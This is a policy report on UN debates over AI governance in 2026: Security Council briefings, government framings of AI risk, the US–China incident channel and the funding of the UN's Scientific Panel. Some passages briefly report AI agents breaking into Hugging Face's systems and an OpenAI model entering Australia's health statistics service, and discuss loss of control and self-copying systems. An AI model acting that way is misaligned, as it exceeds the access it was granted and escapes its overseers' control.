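Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole", which is less specific because the phrase covers disasters from which humanity might recover. He made three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for governments to assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments
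- common standards for testing models, with a system for notifying others of incidents that affect global security

Almost every government has already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so the ban would be relatively easy to agree on. Verification would be harder but more valuable, because a government has little reason to restrain its own companies if it doubts that its rivals will keep their promises.

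Delangue disagreed with the others about what made AI dangerous. According to Xinhua, he thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers may have better systems than defenders, and a few firms and governments may have capabilities nobody else can match. He wanted more open-source AI and a duty to share full records of what AI agents do. He also warned that science-fiction imagery and descriptions of AI as a person spread fear and should not drive decisions. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the current state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

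According to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), Delangue said Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against an attack because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had made some US models less useful to a victim. But attackers can also choose the less restricted model, so the episode doesn't show that removing restrictions would make the public safer.

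### How the permanent members replied

Britain accepted the warning most fully. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies' leaders were telling governments that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards there. Most UN members, including Sierra Leone and Algeria, are not individual members of the G20, so the plan could address frontier risk but exclude many of the governments that had complained of being left out.

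France wanted the rules made within the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged governments to create a global mechanism for governing AI.

The United States opposed both a pause in AI development and a new global governance structure to constrain it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control justified neither. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, also quote his offer to let allies and partners "share in the benefits". His reported words challenged the remedy more and the danger less than the previous year's remark about "so-called" existential risks. The US government was discussing a system for notifying China of AI incidents that same week, so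 it did not oppose all cooperation.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. In the reported parts of his speech, he named no particular danger. China did not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China was therefore closer to France than to the United States on where the rules should be made, though not necessarily on how strict they should be.

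Russia's representative shared Bengio's concern, saying that reducing the risks of AI meant, above all, keeping it under human control. But unlike Bengio, he wanted each state to choose its own controls, with international dialogue limited to governments and based on consensus. National controls might work for a system that stays inside one country, but they would not protect Australia from an agent that a US company was running unless the United States chose to regulate that company.

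None of the five disputed that people should stay in control of AI, at least in the reported parts of their speeches. They disagreed about whether an international body should have any say in how people keep that control.

### The elected members in 2026

Fewer countries were there to raise unequal access to AI this time. Algeria and Sierra Leone had finished their two-year terms at the end of 2025. France also held a briefing, where countries outside the Council do not normally speak, instead of an open debate. Somalia and Pakistan were still members. Pakistan's defence minister had warned in 2025 that AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves less time for diplomacy.

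The elected members also got little attention. Xinhua's Chinese-language report gives the positions of all five permanent members but none of the ten elected ones. The Associated Press report by Borenstein and Peltz quotes only three Council members: Britain, France and the United States. An elected member's speech is still in the public record, but few people outside the UN will read it there.

That week Pakistan, an elected member, supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The warning adds a condition about who benefits from restraint. The condition is reasonable, because a slowdown that froze the current ranking of countries would benefit the countries already ahead. But a limit on the most dangerous capabilities has to restrict somebody's access,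 and the warning includes no test for distinguishing a fair limit from an unfair one.

Among the outside speakers, Delangue came closest to the complaint that African ministers had made a year earlier, because his argument centred on the gap between a few countries and everyone else. He recommended open-source AI as the remedy, and he runs a company that hosts it.

### Company heads as witnesses

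Companies have supplied briefers to three of the four meetings, all except South Korea's. The briefers in 2026 included three executives and one independent scientist.

The main argument for inviting AI companies is that they have information others lack. They have tested unreleased systems, and even the Scientific Panel depends on them for information. A chief executive who speaks to the Council also makes a public statement that governments can quote later. If OpenAI builds a system without strong evidence of safety, any minister can remind Altman of the standard he set. Altman also told members that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions, a point few outside critics could have made as effectively.

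But the guests help define the problem. In Xinhua's detailed account, the executives proposed testing, standards, verification and incident reporting, all of which would let them keep building, and none proposed compensation for people AI had already harmed. A company can also advertise the power of its products by warning that AI threatens humanity. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' dangerous behaviour. Their confirmation is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but it does not show that the executives are right about how to respond.

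No outside briefer at the four meetings spoke as an individual harmed by AI. Delangue came closest, since OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems. But the head of a technology firm has lawyers, engineers and access to journalists, and so has more means of being heard than a parent whose child died after talking to a chatbot.

The peace and security requirement explains only some of this. A Council president might struggle to justify inviting that parent, because the link to international conflict is weak, but could much more easily justify inviting a civilian from a war in which armies use AI to choose targets. Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor, told the Associated Press that a Russian drone had seemingly used AI to make a targeting decision that killed three Ukrainians in August 2026. Their relatives could speak about a harm plainly within the Council's remit.

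The Council already has procedures for hearing from victims and has used them on other subjects. Nadia Murad, a Yazidi woman who had escaped captivity under Islamic State, briefed members in 2015, and two years later they created a team to investigate the group's crimes in Iraq. Members can also hold informal "Arria-formula" meetings, named after a Venezuelan ambassador who arranged for colleagues to hear a Bosnian priest in 1992. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes that Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and hate speech in December 2023.

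Survivors can describe harms they have suffered, but a future extinction has no victims who can testify, so any warning about it has to come from experts and executives. Hearing only from survivors would therefore favour the human security framing, just as hearing mostly from the builders of frontier AI favours the framing of existential and catastrophic risk. A Council president who wanted members to weigh the harms against each other would invite both groups.

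### What the Council has adopted

The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution devoted to AI, and none of the four meetings is known to have produced an agreed statement. A presidential statement, the usual alternative to a resolution, needs the consent of all 15 members, so the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, can block any statement that calls for it.

Two texts come close to addressing AI. In October 2024, under Switzerland's presidency, members agreed a presidential statement on taking scientific developments into account in their work. On 11 September 2026 they were due to adopt another on terrorism, after reportedly tense talks over its references to new technology and to particular groups (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). Terrorism is probably the easiest subject on which members could agree a text that mentions AI, because every member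 can support limits on armed groups that are not represented on the Council.

In the 2025 debate, Slovenia proposed periodic briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security. On 31 December 2025, as its term on the Council ended, it issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognising both AI's potential and the risks of irresponsible use. The statement does not commit the Council's other 11 members.

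The Center on International Cooperation considers a new agenda item or a dedicated AI body unrealistic because the permanent members don't agree. It recommends holding recurring briefings and using existing expert groups to monitor how combatants use AI. These groups could document harm to civilians in particular wars, which would help the human security framing more than a yearly debate does. They would be much less useful for frontier AI, since most of the companies that build it are in countries that aren't on the Council's list of conflicts.

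The Council soon returned to a broader view of AI. On 24 November 2026 it held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres listed dangers to peace, starting with AI on the battlefield, and called AI's possible integration into nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He then warned that falsehoods make peace talks harder, because parties cannot agree on peace if they cannot agree on what is real. He also asked for common baselines and independent oversight for frontier AI, but frontier AI was no longer the subject of the meeting. France's focus on loss of control may therefore have reflected its own choice as Council president more than a lasting change in the Council's priorities.

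Debates can still have some legal effect. The Center on International Cooperation argues that governments build customary international law by repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere. But custom also depends on what states do, and armies are giving AI a larger role in choosing targets while their diplomats endorse human control. A customary rule on frontier AI is further off. A state that consistently objects while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it, and the United States objected to global governance of AI in 2025 and 2026.

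## What governments ask for, and why they choose each framing

The number of delegations that mentioned AI in the General Assembly's general debate rose from five in 2022 to 128, out of 194 speakers, in September 2026. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave both figures when he closed the debate. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. The 2022 figure was unusually low because that year's debate ended about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

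In the general debate each September, leaders give speeches with a voluntary limit of 15 minutes. Because time is short, a mention of AI shows that a government thought the subject worth including. But the number of mentions does not measure what governments fear, since a promise of AI tutors for village schools counts the same as a warning of extinction or Donald Trump's rejection of international oversight of AI in his speech.

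Summarizing the speeches, Rahman said leaders had asked who designs AI, who benefits and who assumes the risks, and that many had treated AI as a question of governance, according to Times of Oman's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Someone worried about either biased welfare algorithms or loss of control could ask all of those questions, so his summary doesn't settle which framing leaders favored. The differences show up in what particular governments asked for.

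### The United States

Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that calls for international supervision of AI were a "globalist scheme". He also dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates by comparing them to warnings about climate change (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). A year earlier, he had told the Assembly that climate change was a "con job". He promised to encourage AI instead of reining it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

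His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in February at an AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, and he blamed "bureaucracies and centralised control" for keeping people from the technology's benefits (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). US officials therefore stress the harm of regulation more than any other. This position serves American interests, because American companies lead the field and any global limit on frontier AI would bind them first.

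Trump also announced that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence". Writers on existential risk use that term for AI far beyond human ability, but in the new American usage it is another name for AI in general. A US official who talks about the risks of super intelligence may mean something as ordinary as faulty software, which is a good reason to classify American statements by content rather than vocabulary.

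### China

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke at the Global Dialogue in July under the theme "Bridging AI Divides". He presented unequal benefit from AI as the main harm and proposed capacity-building as the remedy, with the UN as "the main channel". He defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

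That definition helps China commercially as well as diplomatically. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has pressed other governments to avoid Chinese technology. A country that feels free to choose its own AI products might buy Chinese ones, which are often cheaper and which anyone can download.

Later that month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at its conference in Shanghai. According to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, it started with 29 signatories, mostly low- and middle-income countries, and emphasises technology transfer and development over safety and rights. The signatories equal 15% of the UN's membership so far. Founding a separate body fits awkwardly with calling the UN the main channel. China can reply that the G7 and the Council of Europe also make AI rules outside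 the UN, and that its own body admits countries those groups leave out. But a founder usually has more influence over an organisation's agenda than one of 193 members has over the Assembly's.

Chinese leaders do talk about control. Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). His audience was the only other government that could threaten China with a runaway system. In Geneva, where most of the audience came from countries that build no frontier AI, China's ambassador spoke first about access to AI.

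### Russia, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In its Security Council speech and its November draft resolution, Russia raised both loss of human control and domination by a few countries and corporations, but it wants only national controls and talks run by consensus. Russia has no company among the leaders in frontier AI and faces Western sanctions on chips, so it has little power to shape the rules beyond the veto that consensus would give it.

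The EU described a wider range of harms than any other speaker whose full statement from Geneva is public. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, started with children, whom AI can "manipulate, exploit, and harm". He also raised the energy and water that AI consumes, financial risks from the AI boom, attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in power grids, and artists and journalists who are not paid when their work trains systems that may replace them. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts people's "dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being" at the centre, which matches the human security framing in content. On frontier AI, Viola asked only for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness".

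The EU offered its experience with its own rules for others to draw on. European companies already have to follow those rules, so they would lose less business to foreign rivals if other countries adopted something similar. Viola also promoted AI, describing an "AI-first approach", new publicly supported computing centres and a "sovereign AI ecosystem", which sounds more like the position of a competitor than that of a neutral regulator.

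One of his arguments weighs against early action on catastrophic risk. He complained that "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one" and said that only rigorous, peer-reviewed evidence gives policy a solid basis. That standard is sensible for children's use of chatbots, where researchers can collect such evidence, but poor for loss of control, where the Scientific Panel's evidence dilemma is most severe.

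Britain has gone furthest towards accepting warnings of disaster. It hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the Council in 2026 it endorsed the warnings of the AI companies' leaders and promised to seek global safety standards through the G20. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and runs one of the largest government institutes for testing AI models, so a system of international tests would use skills it already has.

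### The Group of 77 and African governments

The Group of 77 is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, usually with China. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, told the Geneva Dialogue, "Artificial intelligence is, first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, used nearly the same words and warned that these countries risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems trained on their own national data (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

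In Geneva the bloc asked for capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, voluntary financing to pay for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination among UN bodies. Uruguay said the Dialogue's success should depend on whether more developing countries gain access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". Most of this is development language by this report's test.

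Uruguay also cited the Scientific Panel's July report, saying it confirmed what developing countries had long argued about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. Uruguay did not mention the Panel's warnings about loss of control. It mentioned human oversight once, in a list of principles, and added that countries need "concrete support" to apply them.

The bloc had been more specific about harms two months earlier, at a preparatory session in New York on 8 May. There the Group of 77 (2026) raised biased algorithms, the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and the erosion of languages that AI developers neglect. The content of these passages fits the human security framing. Uruguay then made a surprisingly strong claim for a bloc that insists on sovereignty: "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." It went on to identify those risks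 as discrimination, bias, exclusion and "other potential harms".

In the same speech Uruguay objected to "measures that restrict technology flows", which could widen the AI divide. Together, these positions would put firm duties on companies that build AI and as few limits as possible on governments that want to obtain it. The bloc has a plausible reason to be wary of talk about catastrophe. If governments come to see advanced AI as something like nuclear material, the countries that have it will find it easier to justify keeping it from everyone else.

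African governments have the strongest case on access. Researchers and developers in all 54 African countries share fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, according to a figure that Mills attributes to the UN's technology envoy. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". In the Security Council in 2025, African ministers added a historical argument, absent from the group statements, that outsiders had tested or used new technology on Africans. Limits on exported chips or open models would harm most African countries much more directly than a limit on training frontier models, which none of them could train anyway.

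### Small states

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, and their ambassadors described the AI divide differently from the bloc statements. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", which "leaves other countries with a lot of questions". This applies to rich Estonia as much as to poor countries. He also warned that AI in the wrong hands could be used to coerce people, spread propaganda and undermine democratic institutions, which is an obvious worry for a small democracy that borders Russia.

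In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, Tammsaar told Kawamori that developing countries fear AI is moving so fast that "they may not be able to recover and to catch up". This fear treats the divide as a potentially permanent loss, an idea that usually belongs to the existential-risk framing. The loss is not existential because it would fall on some countries and not on humanity as a whole, but both arguments conclude that waiting could be an irreversible mistake.

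Small states can't threaten to withhold chips or markets, but they also gain from running meetings because co-chairs write the summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists AI divides, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes in El Salvador and Estonia's summary. CADE does not list loss of control. Singapore and Rwanda have taken a more practical approach, publishing a playbook in 2024 in which small states share what has worked for them.

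### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

While Trump was rejecting global oversight, his officials were negotiating with China. During his visit to Beijing in May, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue about AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, three days after Trump's speech to the Assembly and at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

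The public text is very short. In both versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and hold their next exchange in November. The White House said that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

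By 17 November, neither the US nor China had announced a date for the November talks or said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary included neither item.

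Even a basic communication channel between the US and China could keep one government from mistaking an AI incident for an attack by the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, but warns that without shared criteria each side could still misread a technical event this way. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments announced work on military crisis communications at the same time, which fits this comparison.

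The US–China channel does nothing to make the break-in less likely, and it excludes all other countries. Even Australia, a close American ally, would not have received a warning through it about the OpenAI model that entered its health statistics service in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

### Coalitions and the call for red lines

The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving on three scales during the Assembly's opening weeks: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal and the UN's own processes, where these efforts "might eventually meet". Britain's plan to work through the G20 and China's new organisation both belong to the first group. An older example is the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that includes Ghana, Kenya and much of Europe. In July it asked for AI governance based on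 international human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

Coalitions can agree on more than the whole UN can, because members choose whom to work with, but the countries hosting the main AI companies can stay away. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Geneva office of a German political foundation, describes an event where speakers offered a partial answer. Countries on the "demand side" buy AI, employ the workers it affects and supply energy and components, so they can attach conditions to all of these. The speakers cited the landmine ban as a precedent. Purchasing power gives countries more influence over AI than it did over mines, since AI companies need foreign customers. It works well for child safety or labour standards, which a company must meet to sell its products. It is much weaker against the risk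 that a company loses control of a model inside its own laboratory, before anyone has bought it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was an attempt to unite people who start from either framing. Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, announced it at the Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, including several Nobel laureates, former heads of state and staff of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement.

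The signatories listed engineered pandemics alongside mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and systematic violations of human rights. The organisers suggested possible red lines, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. The drafters let governments choose among them, which helped to attract signatures but postponed the hard negotiation. The call did not bind any government, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such set of limits.

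### Does framing follow capability?

One explanation for these positions is that states able to build frontier AI talk about catastrophe because they understand the technology and would have to answer for an accident, while states that can't build it talk about access and development.

| Government or group | Leads in frontier AI | Main danger in its 2026 statements | Remedy it wants | Remedy it resists |
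|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Excessive regulation | Bilateral contacts | Global governance |
| China | Yes | AI divide, pressure to take sides | Capacity-building through the UN | Limits on choice of technology |
| United Kingdom | Partly | Disaster from frontier AI | Common safety standards | Leaving safety to companies |
| European Union | Partly | Harm to children, infrastructure and creators | Risk-based rules | Outside influence on the Panel |
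| Russia | No | Foreign domination, loss of human control | National controls | Decisions without consensus |
| Group of 77 | No | AI divide, dependence, bias | Finance and technology transfer | Limits on technology flows |

The idea that countries with more advanced AI focus more on existential risk fits the Group of 77, but not the United States or China, the two most capable countries. The US president dismisses catastrophe, and China speaks mostly about access when it addresses the UN as a whole. Britain and France, which have important AI researchers and companies but are well behind those two countries, did most to bring frontier risk to the Security Council. It may be a mistake to assume that governments share the views of their AI companies. In the United States, the executives and researchers building the systems talk most about losing control of them, and the government publicly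 disagrees.

Some countries without frontier AI also speak about catastrophe. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda accepted the Bletchley text on catastrophic harm. El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Mexico co-sponsored the Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command systems. In 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI, provided that pacing was not used to shut others out. In the Advisory Body's 2024 poll, respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it.

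Of these examples, Pakistan's position is the best evidence, because Pakistan accepted the idea of restraint and then bargained over the terms. The Bletchley declaration and the poll are weaker evidence, because signing the declaration committed nobody to anything and the poll recorded the views of individuals.

### Does framing follow the remedy?

The other explanation is that a government emphasizes the danger that justifies its preferred remedy, which depends on what it wants done or fears that others will do. Talk of catastrophe supports inspections, limits and shared rules. Talk of development supports money and technology transfer, and talk of rights supports regulation of companies.

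This account fits more of the record. It explains why the United States plays down loss of control in the Assembly, where the proposed remedy is global governance, but puts human authority over consequential decisions on the agenda for private talks with China, where the United States keeps control of the outcome. It also explains why the Group of 77 could quote the Panel on concentrated computing power but leave out the part that might justify export restrictions.

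The change in American policy is the closest thing to an experiment on why governments choose each framing. US representatives cited AI's "existential challenges" in March 2024 and mocked such talk in September 2025. The country was at the frontier of AI both times, and the systems had become more powerful in between, but the government and its attitude to international rules had changed.

Even so, the remedy explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any statement serves some interest of the government that makes it. The same pattern would appear if governments were sincere, since those that fear the danger would want limits and those that doubt it would see no need for them. The Trump administration may simply believe that the warnings are exaggerated.

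A state's choice of framing makes some remedies easier to argue for, but it doesn't determine which one the state will support. Russia describes loss of human control as the main problem, yet it rejects international oversight, the usual remedy for that danger. The signatories of the red lines call agreed on a single remedy even though they had very different fears.

A fairer test would be a proposal that addressed the same danger with a different remedy. Negotiators could, for example, offer limits on frontier AI together with guaranteed access to safe models and a say in setting the limits. If governments in the Group of 77 say little about loss of control because they object to the remedy, they would start to talk about it more. Pakistan's conditional support suggests that at least some would. If they showed no interest, it would be more likely that they consider the danger remote.

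Neither explanation accounts for events, which clearly mattered in 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributes the attention to AI at the Assembly to incidents in which people lost control of AI systems and to warnings from company insiders. When Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into the health statistics service, the country's interests and technical capability had not changed, but it had a new reason to care about autonomous agents, unrelated to its place in the industry.

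### Whose fears reach the meetings

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, said in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were absent from major discussions on AI governance. The number comes from the Advisory Body's 2024 report, as Mills notes, and refers to countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives the report examined, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Only G7 members had joined all seven.

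The 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives may still speak at the UN, because the initiatives restrict their membership. According to CADE, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July 2026. Even if all 75 UN members that had joined at least one initiative sent a delegation, more than 80 of the 163 must have come from the other 118. By the same arithmetic, at least 50 of those 118 mentioned AI in the general debate.

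Countries that attend UN talks may still have little influence over them, however. G7 leaders invited the heads of frontier AI companies to their June summit in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A company with a few thousand employees can therefore raise its fears directly with seven of the world's most powerful governments, while a country of 30 million people may get only a few minutes to speak in Geneva. This favours frontier risk in small meetings and access to AI in large ones, regardless of the merits of either concern.

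Speaking through a bloc also limits what governments say. When Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, it could include only what the group's 134 members would accept. Nearly all of them want finance and technology, so those requests stay in. If 20 members feared loss of control and a few others worried that saying so would encourage export restrictions, the group's statements would probably omit the subject. The group's silence on catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about what its individual members think.

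Money limits which governments can take a position different from their bloc's. A government that can't send its own AI specialist will usually rely on the bloc's text. In April the Group of 77 (2026) asked the Dialogue's co-chairs for travel support so that developing countries could take part. The second Dialogue should be cheaper to attend because it will be in New York, where almost every UN member has a permanent mission. However, a mission with five or six diplomats is unlikely to have one who works only on AI.

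## Which AI harms receive UN mandates and money

A government can easily raise any AI harm in a speech, but UN staff can keep working on that harm only if governments assign them the task, known as a mandate, and somebody pays for it. Governments often decide on the mandate and the money months apart and in different committees, and some mandates never receive dedicated funding.

### From a resolution to a budget

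Rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure requires the Secretariat to estimate the cost of a draft resolution that would create new work before the Assembly votes on it. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small group of budget experts, reviews this estimate, called a statement of programme budget implications. The Fifth Committee, in which all member states discuss the budget, then tells the Assembly what the resolution would cost. The Assembly can add money to the regular budget, ask the Secretariat to absorb the cost within its existing budget, or rely on voluntary donors to fund the work.

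A UN mandate on AI can come with very little money. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), the Secretary-General estimated that that year's resolution on military AI would cost $161,100 in 2025. Most of this, $143,800, was for issuing one report, about 50,000 words long, in six languages. The other $17,300 was an internal tax on UN salaries, which the organisation gets back as income. The estimate included nothing for research or inspections. The Secretary-General could not identify any existing work to cancel, so he asked for extra money that would count against the contingency fund, a reserve for new tasks.

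The Fifth Committee considered this estimate alongside four others from the Assembly's disarmament work. The five totaled nearly $800,000, according to a United Nations press account. One was for a new 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. A United Nations budget document records that the Committee wanted staff to make "every effort" to absorb some of that panel's costs, including $46,000 for information technology.

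### The digital office

The Pact for the Future, to which governments attached the Global Digital Compact, went through the same process on a larger scale. The Assembly's president submitted the draft on 20 September 2024, and the Secretariat told governments the next day that 16 of its paragraphs would need money, including five in the Compact. Leaders adopted the Pact on 22 September, before the funding was settled.

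In November Guterres asked for $8,474,000 for 2025, including $3,290,400 for the Compact, according to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The research organisation IISD reports that on 24 December the Assembly approved $2.9 million, about a third of his request, and seven new posts.

The Assembly also decided that day to turn the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy into a permanent UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The new office advises UN leaders, coordinates digital work across the agencies and follows up on the Compact. Guterres had asked for ten new posts for it. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, the Advisory Committee recommended none of them because it thought the envoy's existing posts would be enough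 to start with, and the Fifth Committee followed this advice.

The office's exact share of the money is hard to isolate because its budget section also covers other departments. Guterres's request included $2,691,700 for that section, "overall policymaking, direction and coordination".

The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions also advised against new posts for Ukraine, the Middle East, and gender, peace and security, again mainly because it thought existing staff could do the work. The refusal is therefore not evidence of a judgement on AI.

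### Paying for resolution 79/325

In August 2025 the Assembly gave the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue their mandates but no new money, asking the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates". Drafters often use this wording to get a resolution adopted without an argument over its cost. No separate cost statement for resolution 79/325 appears to be public. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praised the ambition and design of the two bodies, but governments did not match that ambition with new funding.

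The UN's regular budget supports the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI indirectly, through the salaries of people who already work for the UN. The Panel's July 2026 report names 21 people in its secretariat. Nine belong to the UN's digital office, including two who work on fundraising and logistics. The other 12 come from elsewhere in the UN system, such as UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. Three of the 12 help with editing and drafting, and they answer to the Panel on content so that UN managers cannot steer its findings.

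Voluntary funding covers at least part of the rest. The secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American foundation, for financial and in-kind contributions, and says the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without them. By the secretariat's account, then, existing resources were not enough. It does not say how much any donor gave or give the Panel's total budget.

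In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, and asked that their contributions be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of donors' names arguably satisfies the wording of that request, but readers can learn very little about influence from it, because a donor that pays half the Panel's bills has more power over it than one that pays for a conference room.

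In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the Panel because the secretariat does not disclose the amounts or conditions of donors' contributions, or the split between cash and help in kind. They add that this lack of detail is not evidence that donors have captured the Panel. They would like donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody could match one government's money to a particular output.

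The short list of donors is also a practical problem. An earlier UN panel, on digital cooperation, thanked eight governments and four foundations in almost the same words, according to a donor list on the Internet Governance Forum website. They included China, Switzerland, the Ford Foundation, which works on social justice, and the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on catastrophic risk. The Scientific Panel has four donors, so losing one would hurt it more. Neither the United States nor China, where most frontier AI companies are based, is among the four.

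Donors also have to consider how long the Panel will last. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, before the Panel members' terms end in February 2029. Few donors will promise money for work that governments might end early.

Zambia's complaint that developing countries lack secured resources for the second Dialogue has the same cause. If donors do not pay for travel, no part of the UN is required to.

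### The budget cuts

"Existing resources" shrank soon after governments decided to rely on them. Guterres's first budget proposal for 2026 sought more money for both the human rights office and the digital office, according to a United Nations document. He then revised the proposal under UN80, his programme to make the organisation smaller and cheaper. According to the United Nations, the revised version had 15.1% less money and 18.8% fewer posts than the approved 2025 budget.

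On 30 December 2025, governments finished negotiating a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* says it "largely reflects" the proposed reductions. The total is only about 7% below the 2025 figure. The proposed percentage cut was larger because the proposal left out later adjustments for inflation and exchange rates and the one-time cost of abolishing posts.

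The cuts at the human rights office matter for several AI harms because its staff work on surveillance, discrimination and privacy. Guterres proposed eliminating 105 of its posts, and the Advisory Committee recommended cutting another 11%, according to *UN80 reform* (2026) by IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations. There is no public count of how many people in those posts worked on AI. The office also lent the Scientific Panel two of its nine rapporteurs, so cuts to the office could leave the Panel with less help on every subject, including loss of control.

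### The proposed Global Fund for AI

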